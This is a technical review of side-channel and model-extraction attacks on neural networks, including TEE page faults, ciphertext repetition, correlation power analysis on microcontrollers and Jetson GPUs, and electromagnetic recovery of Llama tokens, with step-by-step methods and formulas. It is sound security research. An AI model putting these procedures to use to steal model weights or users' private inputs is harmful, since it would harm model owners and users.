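SparSEEty recovers tokens, not weights. The attacker needs the weights from the start to predict tokens and calculate their patterns. This is realistic if the service uses a public model, and the attack also works on many services that make small private changes to one. The researchers adjusted each model with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights, and kept those weights from the attacker. With 200 neurons, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98, and OPT-6.7b reached 0.91 with 400.

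The result also holds only if the model runs at least partly on the main processor and the software skips inactive neurons. Most large models run on graphics processors. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b rarely produce exact zeros, so Jo and colleagues changed PowerInfer to drop the smallest half of their activations. The successes on those two models apply only to services that do something similar.

The researchers also considered a system that keeps the busiest half of the neurons on a graphics processor, where the attacker can't observe them. Three models were still fully readable with 50 neurons. Nemotron-3-8B scored 0.90 with 400, but OPT-6.7b scored 0.03.

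Like the accelerator's missing writes, these page faults show when a neuron switches on. An attacker who wants the secret weights might try to use them in the same way, by choosing inputs and looking for thresholds. This would be harder with a language model, because text consists of separate tokens and the attacker can't raise an input gradually. Jo and colleagues did not attempt it, but they cite work by Spielman and others that recovered model parameters from protected programs by combining page faults with single-stepping (interrupting a program after every instruction). Newer TEEs include countermeasures that make single-stepping much slower.

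### Repeated ciphertexts and devices on the memory bus

Encrypted contents can leak information too. In some TEEs, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted data, or ciphertext. An observer who can read the ciphertext can tell when a location returns to an earlier value, but not what that value is. If a location holds a neuron's output and one ciphertext keeps coming back, that ciphertext might well stand for zero.

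*HyperTheft* (2024) uses these repetitions to attack the weights of networks inside TEEs. Its goal is to find weights that make a copy behave like the original, though their values may differ from the original weights. Jo and colleagues mention another attack, by Yan and others, that used ciphertexts to learn part of a user's prompt.

A TEE can stop the provider's software from reading ciphertexts. Someone with access to the hardware can bypass this with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module to record the traffic. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on TEEs in 2025. Jo and colleagues cite, among other work, an attack by Chuang and others on Intel's TEEs with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

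The manufacturers reply that their guarantees do not cover physical attacks, which is consistent with how they define the technology. In Intel's model for TDX, the attacker controls the software on the host but has no physical access to it. But a cloud provider has physical access as well as control of the software, so a company that worries about the provider's staff has to rely on locks, cameras and contracts as well as encryption.

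### Dividing a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Large models are often too slow inside a TEE, so some designs run most of the computation on an ordinary graphics processor. The owner shuffles the weights and keeps the correct order secret inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker could recover the order, and with it the weights, in one such design.

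The graphics processor sends the TEE a list of values $a$. The TEE has to return them in a secret order, but an attacker could work out that order by comparing the two lists. To prevent this, the TEE adds a list of random numbers $m$ before reordering. The graphics processor multiplies the result by its scrambled weights, which gives $(a+m)W$, and the TEE subtracts $mW$ to get the correct answer, $aW$.

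Working out $mW$ for new random numbers takes as much effort as the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. The design therefore prepares a fixed set of noise lists $m_1,\dots,m_K$ and their products with $W$ in advance. For each query it mixes them with random coefficients:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i m_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(m_iW).$$

The mixture changes every time but always stays within the same $K$-dimensional space. Suppose $a$ has three values and the only noise list is $(1, 1, 0)$. The TEE then produces $(a_1+\alpha,\ a_2+\alpha,\ a_3)$ before reordering. The noise leaves the third value unchanged, and the difference between the first two is still $a_1 - a_2$, whatever $\alpha$ is. With more values and more noise lists, the attacker has to collect results from many queries to find the combinations that the noise doesn't affect. These combinations reveal how the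 TEE reordered the list.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and report that the method scales to models with 405 billion weights. Their attacker knows the architecture and controls everything outside the TEE, while the TEE works perfectly and leaks nothing through side channels. The attack succeeds because the protocol reuses secret noise. Fresh noise for every query would prevent it, but the TEE would then have to do the slow multiplication that the protocol was meant to spare it.

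## Power and electromagnetic measurements

Someone with physical access to the device can measure how much power the chip draws while it multiplies. The power draw varies slightly with the values of the weights, whereas a dense layer's memory accesses and running time do not, so measuring power can reveal weights that a cache attack cannot.

### Why power depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. Changing a voltage moves electric charge, which takes energy, so an operation that changes many bits draws slightly more current than one that changes few. The changing current also creates an electromagnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

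Attackers predict this effect with two simple models:

- The Hamming weight of a number is the number of 1s in its binary form. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. This model suits microcontrollers, the small processors in household devices, which reset their data wires to zero before each transfer. Only the 1s then change a voltage.
- The Hamming distance between two numbers is the number of bits in which they differ. Going from 6 (0110) to 9 (1001) changes all four bits, so the distance is 4, although both numbers have a Hamming weight of 2. This model suits a register, a small store inside the processor, when a new value overwrites an old one.

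Neither quantity identifies a number by itself. For example, 12,870 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers have a Hamming weight of 8, so an attacker has to combine measurements from many inputs.

### Correlation power analysis

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The chip usually does this in steps, keeping a running sum:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

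If the attacker knows the input $x_i$ and the sum so far, $z_i$, the only unknown is the weight $w_i$. Correlation power analysis (CPA) finds it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace for each.
2. The attacker finds the moment in the traces when the chip computes $z_{i+1}$.
3. For each candidate value of $w_i$, the attacker calculates what $z_{i+1}$ would be for every input and predicts the power draw from its Hamming weight or distance.
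4. The attacker correlates each candidate's predictions with the measurements and picks the candidate with the highest correlation.
5. The attacker uses this weight to calculate the next running sum and moves on to the next weight. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer.

The correlation is Pearson's coefficient. If $h_j$ is the prediction for input $j$ and $t_j$ is the measurement, then

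$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)(t_j-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^2\,\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}}.$$

The coefficient ignores constant offsets and scale, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses.

CPA is practical because it tests one weight at a time. Nine 16-bit weights have $2^{144}$ possible combinations, far too many to try. Testing them separately takes at most $9 \times 65{,}536$ guesses, or about 590,000, and the same traces can be used for all nine.

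Suppose the true weight is 3, the running sum starts at zero, and the measurements equal the Hamming weights. The attacker sends the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 and measures 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3.

| Candidate | Products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
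| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.20 |

Candidates 1 and 2 tie because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, which doesn't change its Hamming weight. For the same reason, 6 would tie with the correct answer if it were on the list. Such ties usually disappear once the product is added to an earlier sum. If the running sum is 1, a weight of 3 gives Hamming weights of 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, while a weight of 6 gives 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4.

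### Networks on microcontrollers

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used electromagnetic measurements to recover both the architecture and the weights of small networks. The networks ran on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. These chips process neurons one after another, so the steps of the computation appear in order in the trace. The attacker does not initially know the architecture, but can send random inputs and observe the outputs.

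Multiplications and activation functions look different in the trace, so the attacker can count the neurons by eye. The time each activation function takes helps to identify it. On the Atmel chip, over 2,000 random inputs, the times were:

| Activation function | Shortest time (microseconds) | Longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 |
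| Softmax | 724 | 877 |

Tanh and sigmoid overlap, but their times vary with the input in different ways.

The trace doesn't clearly show where one layer ends and the next begins. According to *CSI Neural Network*, an earlier version of the work, the attacker can find the boundary by running CPA on a neuron twice, once assuming that it receives the same inputs as the neurons already recovered and once assuming that it receives their outputs. The wrong assumption produces a lower correlation.

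For the weights, the researchers applied CPA to each product $w_i x_i$ as the chip stored it, recovering each 32-bit weight one byte at a time. The first two bytes matter most because they contain the sign, the exponent and the leading digits. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later overview by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, reports that about 200 traces were enough to identify a weight. In one test the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89. Such an error would hardly affect a neural network, although it would make a cipher key useless.

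The overview reports two complete reconstructions on the Cortex-M3. A fully connected network with four layers was 60.90% accurate, and its copy was 60.87% accurate. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 was 78.47% accurate, and its copy was 78.11% accurate. Similar accuracy is good evidence that the copies were useful, but it doesn't measure fidelity.

The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers opened the chip package to get a cleaner signal and lined up the traces using signals that marked the start and end of each computation. The software had no countermeasures, such as doing the multiplications in random order. The researchers argued that an attacker can recover any number of layers because the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Later work on larger networks casts doubt on this claim.

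### Architecture on faster chips

Graphics processors and accelerators do many multiplications at once, so the signals from individual multiplications overlap. Architecture is then easier to recover than weights, because a layer's type and size affect a long stretch of the trace. Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable and found that the signal revealed the network's structure.

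TPUXtract, an attack published in 2024 by researchers at North Carolina State University, recovers a neural network's architecture from the electromagnetic signal of Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for cameras and other small devices. The researchers recorded the signal and divided it into layers. For each layer, they ran candidates on the same kind of chip and looked for the one whose signal best matched the target's. Working layer by layer kept the number of candidates manageable. The researchers reported recovering the layers' types, sizes and other settings with 99.91% accuracy, but the attack did not recover any weights.

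### Weights on a graphics processor

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Manufacturers use them to run neural networks inside robots, drones and cameras. The attack assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture and has an identical device to practise on.

The researchers removed the heatsinks and placed a probe next to capacitors near the chip. They also examined the machine code to find out how Nvidia's software computes each running sum, because the order of the additions and the number of weights in each step determine what CPA should predict.

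To find the right moment in the trace, they used the practice device to make two sets of recordings. One weight stayed fixed in the first set and took random values in the second, and everything else was the same. At each point in time they calculated

$$t = \frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a+s_b^2/n_b}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average signals in the two sets, $s_a$ and $s_b$ their standard deviations, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ the numbers of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 suggests that the signal at that moment depends on the weight.

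The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |

On the Jetson Nano, the analysis took another six minutes per weight. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million weights, so at that rate a single graphics card would need nearly 60 years to recover them all. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues think that a well-funded company or a government could afford it.

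The Orin Nano presents a different problem because it multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in one step and adds all four products to the running sum. The attacker would have to guess four weights at once, which gives $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, combinations. The first layer avoided this because it had only one input channel. In a separate test on a dense layer, the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result, and about 300,000 traces were enough on average. This is harder in deeper layers, where the attacker controls the inputs only indirectly. The attacker can look for traces in which ReLU happened to produce zeros in the right places, but this requires many more traces.

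*BarraCUDA* showed that weights leak from graphics processors, which earlier physical attacks had not shown. But the network had random rather than trained weights, and the attack covered well under 1% of it. Horvath and colleagues expected deeper 16-bit layers to need no more traces than the first two, because the method requires no assumptions about a layer's inputs. Three of them later helped test this expectation in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, and the results were discouraging for the attacker.

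### Simulating an attack on every layer

Qaiss and colleagues studied how hard it would be to recover a complete trained network with perfect measurements. For networks with known weights, they calculated every running sum for thousands of images and used their exact Hamming weights or distances as traces. The simulated attacker knew the architecture and ran CPA on these traces from the first weight to the last. The traces had no noise or misalignment, so any failure came from the network's arithmetic or the method's limits.

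For comparison, they simulated the same kind of attack on AES, the most widely used cipher.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (first round) | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000, for a copy as accurate as the original |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for a copy as accurate as the original |
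| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

Recovering the exact weights is very different from obtaining a working copy. For the 8-layer network, the first layer was easy to recover exactly, but several deeper layers still contained errors even with 150,000 traces.

Depth seems to matter more than the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are similar in size, but ResNet-18 has nearly twice as many layers and needs at least ten times as many traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are too few to establish that, particularly since the figure for one is only a lower limit. Within VGG-11, the number of traces roughly doubled with each layer at first, from 500 for the second layer to 5,000 for the fifth, but growth must then have slowed, because the complete network needed only four times as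 many as the fifth layer.

### Rounding

Rounding is one reason exact recovery is hard. The simulations use 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for running networks. A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets its scale, so large values are spaced further apart than small ones. Neighbouring 16-bit values differ by about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and by about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

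Suppose the running sum is about 8 and the true weight is 0.5. The next possible weight is about 0.5005. With an input close to 1, the two candidates' products differ by about 0.0005, a sixteenth of the spacing between neighbouring sums. After rounding, the two sums will be identical for about fifteen inputs out of sixteen, and the attacker can't use those inputs to determine which candidate is right.

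The correct weight becomes harder to distinguish from its closest rival as the running sum grows. Qaiss and colleagues found that, for the second weight in a sum, the two gave the same result for about half of all inputs. For weights near the end of a long sum, the share approached 100%. If the running sum is more than about a thousand times larger than a product, adding the product doesn't change the sum.

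With a cipher such as AES, wrong guesses about the key produce very different predictions. AES works with exact bytes and mixes them so thoroughly that changing one bit of the key changes many bits of the result.

The leakage model also affects how many traces an attacker needs. Hamming distance produces fewer ties than Hamming weight because it depends on both the old sum and the new one. An accurate copy of the 8-layer network took 5,000 traces with Hamming distance and 20,000 with Hamming weight. An attacker can't choose freely between them, because the hardware determines what leaks.

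### Falling variety in deeper layers

CPA needs varied inputs. If a neuron's input were the same every time, all the predictions for a candidate would be equal and could not be correlated with the measurements. An attacker can vary the images sent to the first layer, but deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. A classifier gradually discards the differences between images of the same class, so these outputs become less varied. ReLU also turns many of them into zeros.

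Horvath and colleagues' expectation about deeper layers was too optimistic because the attack works only if a layer's inputs vary, even though it does not depend on where those inputs come from.

Many earlier attacks used random noise as input, as is usual in attacks on ciphers. In the simulation, photographs gave fewer errors than noise in nearly all layers, and the gap widened with depth, apparently because photographs produce more varied values in the deeper layers.

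Networks with random weights were also poor stand-ins for trained ones, because they made the attack on deep layers look harder than it is. When weights were drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, the computed values grew until they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. With a standard random initialisation, they shrank towards zero. In both cases, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, while the attack got much further on the trained network.

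In convolutional layers, the attacker can partly compensate for inputs that vary too little, because some positions in the image give a filter more variety than others. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues chose the position with the most distinct inputs. With 40,000 traces, this produced an accurate copy of VGG-11, while using one fixed position failed.

### Reversed signs

CPA can also recover a neuron's weights with all their signs reversed, which reverses the sign of each running sum. A floating-point number stores its sign in one bit, so if a neuron's inputs are all positive, reversing the sign of its first weight changes every Hamming weight at that step by the same amount. Correlation ignores constant differences, so 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 and 3, 3, 3, 5, 4 correlate perfectly. Inputs of zero provide a small clue to the correct signs, which is enough in a perfect simulation but would disappear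 in noise.

Sign errors in the last layer of the 8-layer network made the copies extracted with 6,000 and 7,000 traces much less accurate. Each neuron in that layer produces the score for one class, so a reversed neuron gets that class consistently wrong. A few labelled images per class are enough to notice and correct the mistake. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the sign ambiguity affects deeper layers generally, but the attacker can try both signs and see which gives higher correlations in the next layer.

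### Why approximate copies are cheaper

CPA is sequential, so a wrong weight could in principle spoil the recovery of every later weight, but small errors tend to fade. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight to the next possible value and tracked the running sum. Within a few steps, it matched the original sum on more than 80% of inputs because rounding had removed the difference. ReLU also removes differences between negative values by setting them all to zero.

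Rounding therefore makes exact weights harder to find but less important. Other weights can't be recovered because their inputs are zero for every image in the attack, which also means they don't affect the answers to those images. One of the last layers of the VGG-11 copy had many wrong weights of this kind, yet the copy was as accurate as the original.

Qaiss and colleagues also used the copies to prepare attacks with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause misclassification. With 5,000 traces under the Hamming-distance model, these examples fooled the original about as often as examples made with the original itself. The paper therefore calls the copies functionally equivalent for these purposes, a looser standard than agreement on every possible input.

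Larger errors are more damaging because if recovery fails in one layer, the attacker calculates the wrong inputs for the next. For ResNet-18, recovery with 200,000 traces failed at the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of computation on graphics processors at an estimated cost of over $5,000.

A partial copy can still save the attacker work. The attacker can tell where recovery fails because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. They can then build a substitute model from the earlier layers and train only the rest. For all three networks, the attacker needed fewer labelled images to match the original's accuracy when more layers had been recovered.

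### The effect of noise

Noise greatly increases the number of traces the attack needs. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured in units of the signal from one bit, and repeated the attack on the 8-layer network. They needed about 5,000 traces to get a working copy without noise, about 200,000 at $\sigma = 4$, and about 400,000 at $\sigma = 8$. At $\sigma = 16$, even 800,000 were not enough. They describe this growth as exponential, but these figures would also fit slower growth.

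They simulated the conditions of *BarraCUDA* to find a realistic noise level, using random weights and 12.24 million traces. As in the original experiment, they gave the attacker the correct earlier values at each step. At a noise level of $\sigma = 850$, the simulation recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second, consistent with the real results.

A more realistic test used a trained EfficientNet-B0, natural images and an attacker who had to rely on earlier guesses. With the same noise and the same 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.74% of the second layer's. Several conditions changed at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop.

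A rough calculation shows why so many traces can still be too few. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2. The correct candidate's correlation with the measurements is therefore only about

$$\rho \approx \frac{2}{850} \approx 0.0024.$$

With $n$ traces, an unrelated candidate's correlation varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance, or 0.0003 for 12.24 million traces. The correct weight stands out clearly from such candidates.

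It does not stand out from its neighbours. Suppose a wrong candidate's predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the correct ones. Its expected correlation with the measurements is then only 0.000024 lower, while the random error in the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.99)}{12{,}240{,}000}} \approx 0.00004.$$

The attacker would choose the wrong neighbouring value about 28% of the time. Reducing that to 2.5% would take about 140 million traces, and a weight may have many such neighbours. The attacker can narrow a weight down long before finding its exact value, so the share of weights recovered exactly understates what they have learned.

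### How far the simulation applies

The simulation is easier for the attacker in most ways, because a real attacker has to find the right place for the probe, align traces from a chip with an unstable clock, and work out the order of the operations. Better equipment alone will not fix a method that fails with perfect traces.

But the simulation tests only one method of attack. Each simulated trace contains one value per weight, taken from a single position in the image or, in the improved version, from the best position. A real trace contains every use of each weight, and a method that combined them might need far fewer traces. Choosing better positions already made the attack succeed on VGG-11, where it had previously failed.

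The noise level also applies to only one kind of graphics processor and one measurement set-up. Batina and colleagues needed only about 200 traces per weight on their much simpler chips. They also used 32-bit numbers and measured individual products instead of running sums, which avoids the rounding from addition. The simulation therefore doesn't contradict their results on small networks, although a loss of variety in deeper layers could affect their method too.

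Networks that use integers may be easier targets because they avoid floating-point rounding, but Qaiss and colleagues leave this to future work. They think their methods are unlikely to work on large language models, which can have around a hundred layers. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, although they didn't test one.

### Recovering text and other inputs

Physical measurements can also reveal what users send to a model whose weights the attacker already knows. *CSI Neural Network* describes how to recover these inputs from a single trace. The first layer multiplies each input value by many different weights, one per neuron, so the attacker can cut the trace into pieces and treat them as separate measurements of the same unknown value. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover a value reliably.

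In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) took electromagnetic measurements of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a publicly downloadable version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights.

The attack targets the final multiplication, $z = Wh$, which produces the logits. In this model, the hidden state $h$ has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds per generated token, long enough to record a detailed trace. The attacker first collects labelled traces from a reference device and trains a neural network to interpret them, then needs only to record traces from the victim's device.

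The researchers tested three attacks:

- To recognise known words, they trained a classifier on 50 terms related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". It identified the word the model was generating with 97.2% accuracy, while guessing would give 2%.
- To recover words from the full vocabulary, they estimated $h$ from the trace and multiplied it by the public matrix $W$. This was 94.3% accurate on the words used in training. For other words, the correct token was among the 100 most likely in 67% of cases, and its median rank was 54.
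- To learn about the prompt, they trained another model to reconstruct it from the estimated $h$. This recovered the general meaning of the prompt.

The results on unfamiliar words are the most relevant to real conversations, and they are much weaker than the headline accuracy. A median rank of 54 out of 128,256 narrows the search considerably but still leaves the attacker with a long list of candidates. Context could shorten that list, as it did in the page-fault attack SparSEEty.

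The main test was also simpler than ordinary use. The prompt told the model to repeat a greeting followed by the chosen word, so the word was always the second token of the reply. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and an electrical signal marked when the final multiplication began. Alhalawani and colleagues used this signal only to collect data and don't assume a real attacker would have it. They also collected a second data set with 17 different prompts to test whether the method depended on the wording.

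This attack is easier than recovering secret weights because the attacker starts out knowing far more. Identifying one token out of 128,256 takes at most 17 bits of information, and the attacker can use the known matrix $W$ to narrow the possible interpretations of the trace.

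## Attacks that combine leakage with queries

A leak that reveals too little to copy a model can still help an attacker who also sends queries. Cache Telepathy recovers the sizes of a network's layers but none of its weights, and DeepSteal recovers only some of the bits in each weight. In both cases, the attacker still has to train a substitute model. Other researchers have combined queries with leaked information about the size of a model's input, the logits that determine its labels, and the state of its individual neurons.

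### Input size

An image classifier resizes every picture to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who trains a substitute usually has to guess this size. If the target uses 32-pixel pictures and the substitute uses 224-pixel ones, the substitute learns from sharp pictures that the target labeled from blurred versions.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, measured how much a wrong guess costs. Their targets were ResNet-50 networks that classified indoor scenes, everyday objects or bird species, each trained at four input sizes. In the main tests, they sent each target 60,000 pictures from large public collections and trained substitutes on the confidence scores it returned. For the bird classifiers, the substitutes reached the following shares of the target's own accuracy:

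| Target's input size | 32-pixel substitute | 64-pixel substitute | 128-pixel substitute | 224-pixel substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| 64 | 13% | 88% | 79% | 40% |
| 128 | 15% | 59% | 91% | 87% |
| 224 | 16% | 52% | 78% | 89% |

Across all three tasks, the matching size gave the best result in 44 of 48 comparisons. In some cases, 30,000 queries with the matching size produced a better substitute than 90,000 queries with the wrong size.

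To find the input size, Lee and colleagues adapted Cache Telepathy and applied it to the first layer only. This gives the filter width $w$ and the number of positions in the layer's output, $m$, so the output is $\sqrt m$ pixels wide. If the filters move $s$ pixels at a time, and the software adds a border of $p$ zeros on each side, then

$$\text{input size} = (\sqrt m + w - 1 - 2p)\,s.$$

For the target with 128-pixel inputs, the attack estimated $m$ as 4,118.5 instead of 4,096 and $w$ as 3.5 instead of 3. With $p = 1$ and $s = 2$, which the attacker must already know, the formula gives an input size of 129.3 pixels. The attack found the other three sizes exactly.

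Lee and colleagues then trained substitutes with 129-pixel inputs and report up to 5.8 times better performance than an attacker without the leak. That figure comes from the bird classifier, where their substitute reached 87% of the target's accuracy and a 32-pixel substitute reached 15%. But 224 pixels is a common input size for such networks, and an attacker who guessed it would also have reached 87%. Compared with that guess, the leak raised the result from 94% to 99% on indoor scenes and lowered it from 97% to 96% on everyday objects. The leak would help much more against a target with 32-pixel inputs, where guessing 224 is a bad mistake.

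Lee and colleagues also claim to improve fidelity, but they report only accuracy. They didn't consider an attacker who finds the size by trial and error. Such an attacker could send large pictures once, train a substitute at each plausible size on the same answers, and keep the one that agrees best with the target on pictures held back for testing. This would take more computing time but few extra queries.

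### Architecture

Knowing the rest of the architecture helps much less. In another test, Lee and colleagues kept the input size fixed and varied the design of the substitute, using 20,000 queries for each one. Against VGG-16 and VGG-19 targets, ResNet-101, a deeper network of a different design, did at least as well as a substitute with the target's own architecture.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found something similar when the target returned only labels. They attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using the target's own training pictures as queries. One target was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights. Another was ResNet-34, with about 21 million, which its trainers had adapted from a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. The table gives the fidelity of three kinds of substitute:

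| Target | Queries | SimpleNet substitute | ResNet-18 substitute | ResNet-34 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 1,000 | 50.4% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| SimpleNet | 45,000 | 90.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 48.2% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 45,000 | 90.3% | 95.4% | 96.8% |

An attacker who learned that the target was SimpleNet and copied its architecture would have done worse than one who ignored this information and used a ResNet, especially with few queries. Both ResNet substitutes started from ImageNet weights and SimpleNet started from random ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But a real attacker can download a pretrained network whatever the target's architecture.

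The choice of images affected fidelity more than the choice between the two ResNets. With 45,000 queries against the ResNet-34 target, using a ResNet-18 substitute instead of a ResNet-34 lowered fidelity by 1.4 percentage points. Using computer-generated images instead of the target's training images lowered the ResNet-18 substitute's fidelity by 21 points, to 74.0%, and side channels that reveal architecture don't help an attacker obtain better images.

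A leaked architecture is more useful to an attacker who wants to solve for the weights, since most cryptanalytic methods require the width of every layer. Even this advantage is shrinking. Shen and colleagues recovered the widths of fully connected networks from precise outputs, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

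### Logits that the service withholds

A service can keep its logits private by returning only a label, but the model still has to compute them to choose the label. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) recovered the logits of a handwritten-digit classifier from the electromagnetic emission of the microcontroller running it. The classifier had ten logits, stored as 8-bit numbers.

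The attack measures the softmax step. The software first looks for the largest logit by going through the list and comparing each value with the largest so far. For each comparison, the chip loads the logit into a register, and its emission depends on the logit's value. The attack has two stages:

1. On an identical device, the attacker records traces for known logits and trains a neural network to recognise each of the 256 possible values. This took 1.9 million traces. The researchers changed the software on this device so that all values appeared equally often, because most logits in a trained classifier are low.
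2. The attacker sends the same input to the target several times, records a trace each time, and combines the evidence to choose the most likely value for each logit.

Coqueret and colleagues measured how often the attack found a logit's exact value, but not how far off the wrong answers were. A simpler statistical method was right about 66% of the time after 11 traces. The neural network recovered all ten logits within five traces, with a 100% success rate over ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate for a given logit could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

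The researchers used the logits to create adversarial examples, not to copy the model. They changed a picture slightly, calculated from the logits how the probabilities shifted, and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake. With five traces per step and up to 10,000 steps, one picture could require 50,000 runs of the model. All the resulting examples fooled the target, compared with 57% of those made on a substitute model trained from labels. The comparison favours the side-channel attack because the attacker keeps adjusting each picture until it fools the target.

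### Why returning only labels stops working

With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.32 bits, while ten 8-bit logits can carry up to 80 bits. An attacker with these measurements can therefore use methods that the provider meant to rule out. Richer outputs also make better training data. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared training on labels with training on probabilities reported better substitutes from probabilities.

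The leak can reveal more than the official probabilities would. When calculating probabilities, the software in this experiment ignores any logit more than 8 below the largest, but the attack recovers those logits too.

Leaving out the softmax would not stop the attack, because a device that returns a label still has to find the largest logit, and the attack exploits this search. The chip processes the same scores even when the service doesn't return them.

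Coqueret and colleagues suggested using the recovered logits for model extraction but did not test this. The logits should be good enough to train a substitute model. They would be much less useful for cryptanalytic attacks that solve for weights from raw outputs, because those attacks depend on differences far smaller than one step of an 8-bit number.

### Watching neurons switch

In the hard-label attack of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker learns about hidden neurons from bends in the decision boundary. A bend shows that some neuron has switched between active and inactive, but not which one. A later study, *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024), uses electromagnetic measurements to detect the switch instead, so the attacker can deal with each neuron separately.

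The attacker measures a microcontroller's emissions as it computes ReLU for one neuron after another. To guard against timing attacks, the software in the study takes the same time whether or not the neuron is active. It turns the sign of the neuron's value into 32 bits, all 1s if positive and all 0s if negative, and uses them to keep or erase the value. The two bit patterns have Hamming weights of 32 and 0, so emissions can differ greatly even though the running time is constant.

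The attacker records 10,000 traces with random inputs, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into two groups. The attacker then assigns each new trace to the group it resembles more. The attacker doesn't need an identical device to practise on and doesn't yet have to know which group means "active".

Each hidden neuron can now be treated like the two-feature classifier in the earlier label-only example. The attacker doesn't know the neuron's value but can tell when two inputs lie on opposite sides of its boundary. The extraction of a layer goes as follows:

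1. For each neuron, the attacker finds two inputs that put it in different states, then repeatedly tests the midpoint to locate a critical point, where the neuron switches. This takes about 40 tests per point.
2. Every critical point $x$ satisfies $w\cdot x+b=0$. For a neuron with $n$ inputs, $n$ independent points determine the weights and bias up to a common factor. With two inputs, for example, the points $(-0.25, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ give $b/w_1 = 0.25$ and $b/w_2 = -0.5$.
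3. The attacker compares the neurons in the layer to find out which are in the same state for a given input. The only remaining question is which state is the active one. The attacker tries both answers, and the wrong one makes the equations for the next layer inconsistent.
4. The attacker calculates the layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and starts again.

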